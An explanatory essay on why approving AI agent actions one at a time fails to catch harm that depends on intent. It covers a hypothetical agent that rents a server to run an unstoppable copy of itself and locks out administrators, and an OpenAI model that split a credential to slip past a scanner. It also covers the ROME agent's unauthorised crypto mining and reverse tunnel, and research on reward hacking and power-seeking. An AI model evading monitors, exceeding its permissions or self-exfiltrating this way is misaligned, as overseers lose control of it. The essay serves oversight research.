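# Supervising AI actions whose harm depends on intent: the limits of approving each action separately

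## How people approve an AI agent's actions one at a time

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Because an agent can delete files or spend money along the way, many products use per-action approval, in which the agent proposes an action and the software holds it until a person accepts or refuses it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes per-action approval as the most common and simplest safeguard for agents.

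Approving actions one at a time works well when an action is obviously harmful. Anyone who knows the business can refuse a request to wipe the customer database. It works much less well when the danger depends on what the action is for, as it does with many of the actions by which an agent gains money, computing power or access.

### The approval step

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the file to delete or the address to write to. A program called the harness, which holds the tools and passwords, carries out the call and returns the result to the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists approval gates among the parts that working harnesses add.

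Few harnesses send every call to a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual way to sort them. Deny rules come first and block certain actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through without a prompt, and a person reviews anything neither set covers. The designer writes the rules based on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

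The agent stops at each remaining tool call. Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*, a guide for developers who build on its programming agent Claude Code, describes a function that receives the tool's name and input and must return either allow or deny. According to Anthropic's guide to user input, execution stays paused until the answer arrives. The user usually sees a line or two of text and a pair of buttons.

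The person approving an action normally sees the tool, the arguments and the target, but even these can be hard to interpret. Approval prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes this complaint and gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks like routine installation, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

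The larger omission is the action's context. Hossain and colleagues argue that a reviewer judging a request has to know what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt shows only part of what is about to happen and leaves out the rest. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable. To recognize the breach, the reviewer has to know that the file contains raw rows and that the user allowed only totals. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation,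 in contrast to a local violation, which is evident from the call itself (a transfer to a prohibited recipient, for instance).

Besides knowing what the agent has already done, the approver needs to keep in mind its multi-step plan, its goals and the current state of the work at each decision, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current interfaces give little support for this.

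### Three requests, two plans

Take an agent that runs a company's data analysis. One afternoon it puts three requests to the engineer on duty, a few minutes apart.

| What the engineer sees | Under plan A | Under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent one standard server from the company's usual cloud provider | The server runs a backup job every night | The server runs a copy of the agent |
| Open a storage account with the same provider | The account holds copies of the company's data | The account holds the files from which the agent can start itself again |
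| Create an access key for the storage account | The job can save its copies with nobody logged in | The copy can fetch its files with nobody logged in |

Plan A is a nightly backup. Plan B keeps a copy of the agent running where the company cannot stop it. The copy runs on a machine without the company's approval software, and it first changes the login details to lock out the administrators. The three requests are word for word the same under both plans.

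A careful engineer would see nothing odd in these actions, because an agent that works with data needs storage. A designer who sorts actions by reversibility and damage would rate the server as low-risk, since the company can cancel it and the bill is small. The engineer might look twice at the access key, but the text would be the same under either plan. This case is also harder in one way than the invoice case, where a full log would have exposed the raw rows. Here the log may show nothing useful, because when the engineer decides, the agent may not yet have taken any step that distinguishes plan B from plan A.

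In this example, the company is the *principal*, the person or organization the agent acts for. The engineer is the *overseer*, the person who judges what the agent does, with or without the help of software. Often the same person has both roles, but Zhu and Cai separate them because an operator may approve actions or take over on behalf of a principal who is elsewhere. The agent's *trajectory* is the whole sequence of its actions and what it observed after each. Its *plan* is the goal that an action serves and the steps meant to follow it.

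*Intent* has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers the outcomes the agent acts to bring about, but not the side effects it merely foresees. Under plan A, the agent foresees a monthly bill, but it does not rent the server in order to produce a bill.

The agent wants the server only as an *instrumental goal*, something that helps it reach another goal. Money, computing power, access rights, information and influence help with almost any goal, whether that is making a backup or escaping. Gaining such things, known as *resource acquisition*, is therefore the standard example of an action that does not reveal its purpose.

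A company would like its agent to be *corrigible*, meaning disposed to accept and assist correction by its principal, including being shut down. An agent following plan B is not. A corrigible agent would presumably mention what the server was for, though theorists disagree about how to build one that does so reliably.

The engineer would naturally ask the agent about its plan. The agent's answer would be a *disclosure*, a statement of its plan and its reasons, and it might settle the matter. But an agent following plan B could attach a description of plan A to all three requests. Two questions are therefore central to this subject: what does an overseer miss by reviewing each action separately, and when does disclosing the plan make up for it?

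### Approval prompts in current products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of the five asked the user to decide at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, asked by default but had an optional automatic reviewer that users could switch on or off for a whole session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under a setting labelled "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. According to them, users mostly have to choose between frequent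 prompts and automatic review that they cannot inspect or control.

Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Users can still choose a manual mode with the old prompts, and the prompts also return when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

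The classifier replaces the human reviewer but still passes or blocks one action at a time. It has more information than a person who sees only an approval prompt, because it also reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

The company's stated reason was that users had stopped reading permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, users approved 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. This is limited evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands, and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. The same source offers stronger evidence. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some surely rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, not because they saw danger, but the difference suggests that users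 engage with plans in a way they seldom do with single commands.

Users' own reports fit this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half (47.7%) believed they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of working faster. Measuring how often reviewers, attentive or not, let a bad request through requires experiments. In the one by Hossain and colleagues, people with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe actions.

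The survey also shows how people judge requests when they do review them. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear bounds, and 67.3% were less willing when it did not match the task. These are sensible rules of thumb, but a competent request under plan B satisfies the last two. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. When there are only two buttons, an engineer who refuses the server has not told the agent to stop looking for a machine elsewhere.

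### How long agents now work alone

Per-action approval assumes that someone is there to answer, which is still true for most uses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly.

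New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks one likely explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

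Agents have since run for longer. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories that is partly an advertisement, one engineer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and finished three pieces of code while he slept. If it had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first prompt until he woke up. His account doesn't show that leaving an agent alone for seven hours is safe. Zhu and Cai warn against a similar mistake with benchmarks that rate agents by how long their tasks would take a person. These ratings measure how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can be left unattended.

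OpenAI ran into the problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many safety controls either block a single action or ask the user to approve it, and that they fail to track what an agent is working towards when its actions unfold over hours, days or weeks. During internal use, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation's own servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access credential in the command. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran, so the whole string never reached the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it to a limited group only after adding a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can halt the session for the user to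 inspect.

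## Why a single action does not reveal its purpose

The engineer who receives the request for a server wants to know which plan it belongs to. The request is evidence of a harmful plan only if agents with harmful plans make such requests more often than agents with harmless ones. If both make them equally often, the engineer learns nothing about the plan from the request, however carefully they read it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large this difficulty is.

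### The odds calculation

The rule is easiest to use in odds. A 1% chance of a harmful plan is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(S \mid r)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid S)}$$

Here *H* is the harmful plan, *S* is the safe one and *r* is the request. The left side is the odds of a harmful plan after the engineer has seen the request. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the engineer saw it. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the request is under the harmful plan than under the safe one.

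As an invented example, suppose the engineer initially puts the chance of a harmful plan at 1%, and a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. If *p* is the chance of a harmful plan, and a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 9*p* from approving and 1 − *p* from refusing. Refusing is better once *p* passes 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each of the three requests (the server, the storage account and the access key) is three times as likely under a harmful plan as under a harmless one, and that the requests are independent of each other given the plan.

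The server request moves the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of 2.9%. The engineer approves it, which is correct given the stated costs. If the engineer then judges the storage account and key requests separately, starting from 1% each time, each also reaches 2.9% and is approved. An engineer who weighs the requests together multiplies the ratios instead.

| Requests weighed together | Odds of a harmful plan | Probability | Cheaper decision |
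|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | – |
| Server | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | Approve |
| Server and storage account | 9 to 99 | 8.3% | Approve |
| Server, storage account and key | 27 to 99 | 21.4% | Refuse |

At a probability of 21.4%, approving has an average loss of about 1.9 units and refusing about 0.8. The engineer who looked at each request separately approved all three, and reasoned correctly about each given what the prompt showed. Refusing becomes the better choice once the odds rise from 1:99 to above 1:9. That takes a likelihood ratio of more than 11, and no single request came near it. More requests would not correct the error. After ten, the combined probability would be 99.8%, but the engineer who started afresh each time would still estimate 2.9%.

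This assumes that the requests are at least somewhat more likely under the harmful plan. If they are equally likely under both plans, as in the example of the backup and the escaping copy, every ratio is one, and the probability stays at 1% however many requests the engineer reads. Changing the threshold for refusal would not separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones either. An engineer who lowered it to 0.5% would refuse every such request, though 99% would come from agents with harmless plans, and one who kept it at 10% would approve them all. To tell the two groups apart, the engineer needs information about the plan, such as what the server will run or why the task needs it.

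Two of the assumptions are questionable. The ratios multiply only if the requests are independent once the plan is fixed, and real requests often aren't. An agent that has rented a server for backups will almost certainly need storage and a key next, and so will an agent that rented it for a copy of itself. The first request might then have a ratio of three while the later ones add almost no evidence, which leaves the probability of a harmful plan near 2.9%. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Agents with harmless plans may often read confidential files and often email outsiders, but seldom do both in one task. The two actions together can then be strong evidence even though neither is on its own, as in the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues describe.

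The 21.4% also depends on the assumed starting share of agents with a harmful plan. If that share were one in 100,000, the same three requests would raise the chance of a harmful plan to only about 0.03%, and the engineer would need nine such requests before refusal became the right choice. The true share is hard to estimate for a working agent, so the 21.4% is not a forecast.

The likelihood ratio may also shrink over time, because an agent can choose how its requests look. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that a model that knows enough about its own situation could limit its misbehaviour to cases where it predicts that nobody will notice. They add that penalizing detected misbehaviour may teach a model to misbehave more subtly. If developers trained an agent on the requests that engineers refused, it might learn to drop harmful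 plans, but it might also learn to word its requests the way harmless agents do, which would push the ratio towards one.

### Why resources are the hard case

Hardly any harmless plan involves wiping the customer database, so a request to do so might be 100 times as likely under a harmful plan as under a harmless one. That single request would then raise the chance of a harmful plan from 1% to just over 50%, and the engineer could refuse it without any history or explanation. A request for a server cannot be this informative, because a server is useful for so many plans, both harmful and harmless.

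Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, an idea researchers call *instrumental convergence*. An early statement of it, Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew up a similar list: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) discusses this list.

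Carlsmith argues, roughly, that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, and that an agent that plans and has an accurate enough picture of the world can notice this. Other things equal, the agent then has an incentive to gain and keep power, whatever its objective. He explains power in terms of options. An agent that can reach more outcomes is more likely to be able to reach one it ranks highly. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems whose objectives are faulty, but he remarks in a footnote that systems with unproblematic objectives also have incentives to seek forms of power, though a good objective can include limits on which forms are acceptable.

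Instrumental convergence predicts that safe agents will gather resources as well as dangerous ones, though writers on AI risk usually cite it as a reason to expect this from dangerous agents. Since both kinds of agent are more likely to gather resources, seeing an agent do so gives a reviewer poor evidence that it is harmful, even though the same behaviour would make a harmful agent dangerous.

Turner and colleagues turned the point about options into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a toy case, an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to three. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, an agent that plans perfectly will turn right three times out of four. Shutdown resembles the left path because it leaves the agent a single future, while holding a server resembles the right.

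If the agent turns left at the fork, an observer knows which final state it wants, but a right turn leaves three possibilities, and the agent's next steps may be the same for all of them. If harmful and harmless goals are each spread evenly over the four states, both kinds of agent turn right equally often, so the ratio is one.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Turner and colleagues model the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and study *optimal policies*, rules of action that collect as much reward as possible. They show that when the environment has certain symmetries (in the toy case, any final state could swap its reward with any other), most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" refers to the number of possible reward functions, but developers do not pick one at random, and training may not find the optimal policy for the one they pick.

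### Do trained models behave this way?

The main objection to applying the theory to present agents is that trained models differ from optimal policies, and Carlsmith accepts much of it. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false for particular systems. His example is an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. It might plan cleverly to do this without ever considering seizing more computers or resisting correction. Training presumably selects against visible power-seeking, which could leave a system with habits of thought that avoid such plans. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this, because the system would have to consistently pass over a useful step while knowing enough to recognize that the step is useful.

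Other trained agents gather resources that are no longer useful. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys, even though most of them could no longer open anything. An overseer looking for a plan behind the extra keys would have found none, because training had apparently taught the agent to value keys for their own sake.

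Direct measurements on language models are recent, and their results are mixed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model tried many answers to mathematics or coding problems, a program checked them and rewarded the correct ones, and training strengthened whatever earned a reward. If rewarding success leads to power-seeking, one might expect to see it at this stage.

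They gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model then judged whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning. Such answers made up 25.0% of the total before reinforcement learning and a separate stage of preference training. The share reached 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% in the final version. In preliminary results for a larger model in the family, it also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

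The decline is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. The evidence for the peak is weaker, because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point. The test also covers only what one family of models writes about set scenarios. None of its six categories is simply acquiring resources, and a model can ask for a server without writing anything that sounds like power-seeking.

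Alparslan and colleagues also point to philosophical work on the opposite tendency, instrumental *divergence*, in which agents with different goals choose different intermediate steps. The more the early steps of harmful and harmless plans differ, the further the likelihood ratio moves from one, and the more a reviewer can learn from a single request. Some plans surely do differ this way. An agent trying to lock administrators out needs their passwords, while one making backups does not. But this helps the reviewer only if the plans differ at the step under review, and when an agent requests servers, storage or ordinary access, they often diverge later.

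The objection from trained models therefore affects the engineer's starting probability much more than it affects how well requests can be told apart. If present models seldom seek power, either for its own sake or as a means, the engineer should start below 1% and has reason to worry less about each request. But the requests remain just as hard to tell apart, because harmless agents make them too. Data agents need storage and programming agents need machines to run their tests, regardless of any theorem about optimal policies.

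### Hidden purpose, accumulated harm and changed purpose

So far the engineer's problem has been a *hidden purpose*. When the engineer decides whether to approve an action, the missing fact already exists, but only in the agent's plan. If the agent described that plan truthfully, the engineer would refuse. Approving each action separately also fails in two situations where a truthful description of the plan would not change the engineer's decision.

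In one of these cases, harm accumulates although nobody intends it. Suppose an agent creates a new access key for every job it sets up, each job is worth doing, and each key has a 0.5% chance of leaking within a year. An engineer who weighed any one key against the value of its job would approve it. With 100 keys, the chance that at least one leaks is 39% if the leaks are independent. The agent does not intend any leak, so an engineer who knew its intent perfectly would still approve all 100 keys without seeing their combined risk. In the invoice case, by contrast, an attacker intended the harm from the start.

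In the other situation, the agent's purpose changes after it has the resource. Say it really did rent the server for nightly backups. Two months later the company moves its backups elsewhere, and nobody cancels the server. The agent, now on a different task, finds the idle machine and still has a valid key to it. Or it reads a document containing instructions planted by an attacker and follows them. No harmful plan existed when the engineer approved the server, so even an honest and complete disclosure would have described a backup job.

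Approval prompts are badly suited to this because they apply when the agent acquires a resource. A key made for one job usually works for any job within its permissions, and an agent may trigger no new prompt when it uses something it already has. The engineer could have asked excellent questions in the first week and still have had no say in the later use that mattered. The relevant evidence appears only when the agent starts using the server for its new purpose.

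The three failures can follow one another in the same project, which makes them easy to confuse afterwards. If an investigator finds a copy of the agent on a rented server, the agent may have rented the server to hold the copy, or it may have rented dozens of servers in good faith and only later decided to use one for this. The log of approved requests would look the same in both cases, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had planned the copy from the start.

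### The ROME agent

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba recorded a case of an agent taking resources that nobody had asked it to take. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how they built ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work. During reinforcement learning, the agent works through tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The system scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well.

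Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. The violations kept returning at irregular times over several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs, they saw that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic.

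According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside a protected network and lets an outside computer reach back in, so a filter on incoming traffic may not stop it. No task prompt had asked for mining or tunnels, and the tasks did not require them. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) that the team responded by tightening its restrictions and changing its training. The new training included tasks with hidden security traps, paired with examples of how to complete them safely.

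The processors already belonged to the training run, so the agent did not need to request them. In this respect, the case is closer to the reuse of the backup server than to the first request for one. There was also no approval prompt, because the agent's tool calls ran automatically as part of training.

Reports disagree about why the agent did it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with the "convergent instrumental goals" that safety researchers have long warned about. On this reading, the agent took computing power and money because they would help it achieve some other goal. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* gave an explanation closer to reward hacking, Ngo and colleagues' term for gaining high reward by exploiting flaws in how the designers specified it. In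 that account, training had encouraged the agent to explore sequences of actions that earned rewards, and some of these led outside the sandbox.

The published details don't establish that mining was either an instrumental goal or an exploited reward. To be an instrumental goal, mining would have to serve some further goal that money or processors would help the agent reach. The team identifies no such goal and does not describe the agent spending any proceeds. To be an exploited reward, mining would have to raise the agent's score, and the team identifies no scoring flaw that would have rewarded it. A more ordinary explanation is that the scoring didn't penalize mining, so a run that solved its task and also mined could have scored as well as one that only solved the task. This would explain how the behaviour persisted, but not how it began.

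The team's phrase "instrumental side effects" is ambiguous about intent, since "instrumental" implies a goal and "side effects" implies that the agent wasn't aiming at the result.

It is not certain which model was responsible. The press attributed the mining to ROME, and *Let It Flow* does mention reinforcement learning. But it describes the incident in the part on preparing training data, and the team used several other models to generate such data. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's rewards cannot explain it. According to a statement on X attributed to Alibaba, a model auditing a server for unusual processor use decided to simulate a miner so that it would have a suspicious process to find, all inside an isolated sandbox. That would make the mining a misguided attempt at the task, but that account is hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an outside address and alerts that recurred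 over several runs.

General evidence about reward hacking makes it reasonable to suspect the rewards in a case like ROME's, but it cannot show what happened on Alibaba's servers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training them to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate of reward hacking by 32% to 170%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that covers two earlier studies of the problem, is more cautious and rates their combined evidence "weakly plausible".

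An engineer asked to approve the mining command would probably have refused, since there is no ordinary reason to mine cryptocurrency while training a programming agent. The reverse tunnel is harder to judge, because administrators use such tunnels to reach machines behind a firewall. The researchers had far more information than an approval prompt provides, because they could study the model's logs, the training records and the firewall's alerts together afterwards. They used these to work out what the agent had done, but why it did so remains a matter of interpretation.

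## What it means for an AI agent to intend something

Alibaba's researchers traced the mining to an agent's own tool calls, but readers of their report still disagree about what the agent was trying to do. To settle this, they would need a definition of intent that does not assume a human mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, looks for one in law, which already recognises that companies can commit crimes. The comparison between companies and AI agents is imperfect because companies consist of people who have their own intentions. Ashton also mentions New Caledonian crows, which make hooks to pull grubs out of trees and can plan ahead for using a tool.

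On Ashton's account, an agent can have intentions without having feelings. It must be able to choose between actions, predict what each would cause, and prefer some results to others.

### The counterfactual test

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken that action had it made no difference to the outcome. An action makes no difference to an outcome that is certain to happen anyway, or that cannot happen whatever the agent does.

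*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition by considering what an agent would do if an outcome were going to happen anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

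The test also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans first. It would skip that step if the beans were already in the machine, so by this test it intends to get them. Ward and colleagues make the same point about resisting shutdown, because a switched-off robot cannot deliver the coffee.

Leaving out the parts that deal with chance, their condition is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_{Y_{\pi}}\right]$$

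Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π̂ is an alternative it could have followed. *U* is utility, a number for how much the agent values the result, and 𝔼 is the average. *Y* is a set of outcomes. The subscript means these outcomes turn out as they would have under π, even though the agent follows π̂. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if the inequality holds and no smaller set satisfies it.

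### The server request under both plans

Suppose an agent following plan A values a nightly backup at 10, and an agent following plan B values a running copy of itself at 10. Both count the server's bill as a cost of 1, so renting the server is worth 9 to each. The only alternative is not renting, whose value depends on what the agent would have without the server.

| What the agent would have without renting | Value of not renting, plan A | Value of not renting, plan B |
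|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The nightly backup | 10 | 0 |
| A running copy of itself | 0 | 10 |
| The server | 10 | 10 |
| The bill | −1 | −1 |

An agent intends any outcome that, if already in place, would raise the value of not renting to at least 9. Under plan A, the agent intends the backup as its *end*, the thing it wants for its own sake in this example. Under plan B, the end is the running copy. Under either plan, the agent also intends the server as a *means*, because it could reach its end without renting if the server were already there.

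The bill counts as a *foreseen side effect* under both plans, because an agent that had to pay it anyway would still want to rent. Plan A requires the rule about smaller sets, because if the agent had both the backup and the bill anyway, not renting would be worth 9 and the inequality would hold. The backup alone satisfies the inequality, so the rule excludes the bill from what the agent intends.

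The engineer sees only the case in the first row, where both agents ask for a server. If the backup already existed, only the plan B agent would still ask for one. To tell the two apart, the engineer needs to know what the agent would have done in a situation that did not occur.

Agents can also have more than one purpose. Suppose an agent values the backup and the copy at 10 each, so that renting is worth 19. If it already had either one, not renting would be worth 10, and it would still rent. It would stop only if it had both, which would make not renting worth 20. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which a man plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one. The definition handles such cases by testing sets of outcomes together. An engineer who finds that the agent still wants the server after someone else has arranged the backup knows that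 it has another reason, but not what that reason is. To find out, the engineer has to think of the right outcome and test it. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

The result also depends on how the engineer describes the world. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. If the model represents the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person intended the collision but not the death. If it represents them as one event, the person intended the death. The backup server raises the same ambiguity because it runs without the company's approval software. An engineer who treats "a server" and "a machine without approval software" as one outcome would conclude that even the plan A agent intended to have an unsupervised machine. Treating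 them separately gives the more sensible answer that the lack of supervision was a side effect.

An unintended side effect can still be a reason to refuse. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), uses the example of an owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance. He would have planted the bomb even if the passengers would have been safe, so the counterfactual test does not count their deaths as intended. The law can still hold him guilty of murder because he knew they would almost certainly die if the bomb went off. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*. Similarly, if the plan A agent knew its backup job would bring down the company's website every night, the engineer would want to refuse the server, even though the agent was not trying to bring the site down.

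### Evidence that a single request lacks

An overseer cannot look up an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The investigator guarantees an outcome in advance and watches whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the agent intended that outcome.

They apply this to two agents that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One agent had trained only with the coin there, while the other had trained with coins in many places. On a normal level, both run right and end up with the coin. When the researchers put the coin in front of the first agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running right. With the coin in front of it, the second agent no longer headed for the end. Watching more normal levels would not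 have revealed this difference.

The same method works on language models, at least in simple cases. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They infer that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. These were hand-made demonstrations on an older model, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

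A company could do something similar with its data agent by restoring it to its state before the request, telling it that another team already backs up the data, and running it again. The company could also offer the agent a server with the approval software installed, which would suit plan A just as well but defeat plan B. It would need several runs because language models usually pick their words partly at random. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates the danger of relying on one run by describing a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program trades and denies it a quarter of the time, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone.

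A capable agent might recognise the changed condition as a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses an experiment in which models, when asked, identified transcripts of evaluations better than chance. This is far from proving that an agent would disguise its plan, but it makes withdrawing the request weaker evidence of plan A than it would be if the agent could not recognise a test.

Another source of evidence is the agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes as it reasons before answering or acting. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" and added that the user would only do so after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and its behaviour matched this reasoning, since it changed its approach once the user had said the word.

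However, the text may not show when or why the model made its choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move. The move it favoured typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text announced a decision, the favoured move had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). An overseer therefore can't assume that the reasons written just before the announcement produced the choice.

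Access to the model's internal workings could in principle avoid this problem. Ashton considers the ability to look inside an algorithm a great advantage over human cases. So far, finding information inside a model has been easier than showing what that information does. Okcu and colleagues could read much of what the model represented about its situation from its internal activity, but editing that activity gave them only limited control over its moves.

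### How courts infer purpose from lawful acts

Courts have to judge a defendant's intent without being able to rerun the decision. Ashton quotes the trial judge in the English case *R v Moloney*, who told jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and had to judge his intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a way to trace legal fault in AI systems, notes that courts routinely infer intent from patterns of conduct.

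In spoofing, a form of market manipulation, a pattern of acts can reveal a purpose that no single act does. Ashton describes spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution, to mislead the market about supply or demand. Traders are ordinarily allowed to place and cancel orders, so it is the purpose that makes spoofing an offence.

Suppose a trader places a large order to sell shares. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will fall, and it does. The trader then buys a small number of shares at the lower price and cancels the large order. The trader may simply have changed their mind. But that becomes hard to believe if the records show the same sequence 200 times, and the trader cancels the large order soon after the purchase goes through but leaves it in place when the purchase doesn't. The records come close to the counterfactual test because they show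 that the trader stops wanting the sell order once they have bought the cheaper shares.

The engineer who receives the first server request is in the same position as an investigator who has seen only one large order. A regulator can wait for a pattern and still punish the trader afterwards, but with plan B, one approved server may be enough to put the copy outside the company's control.

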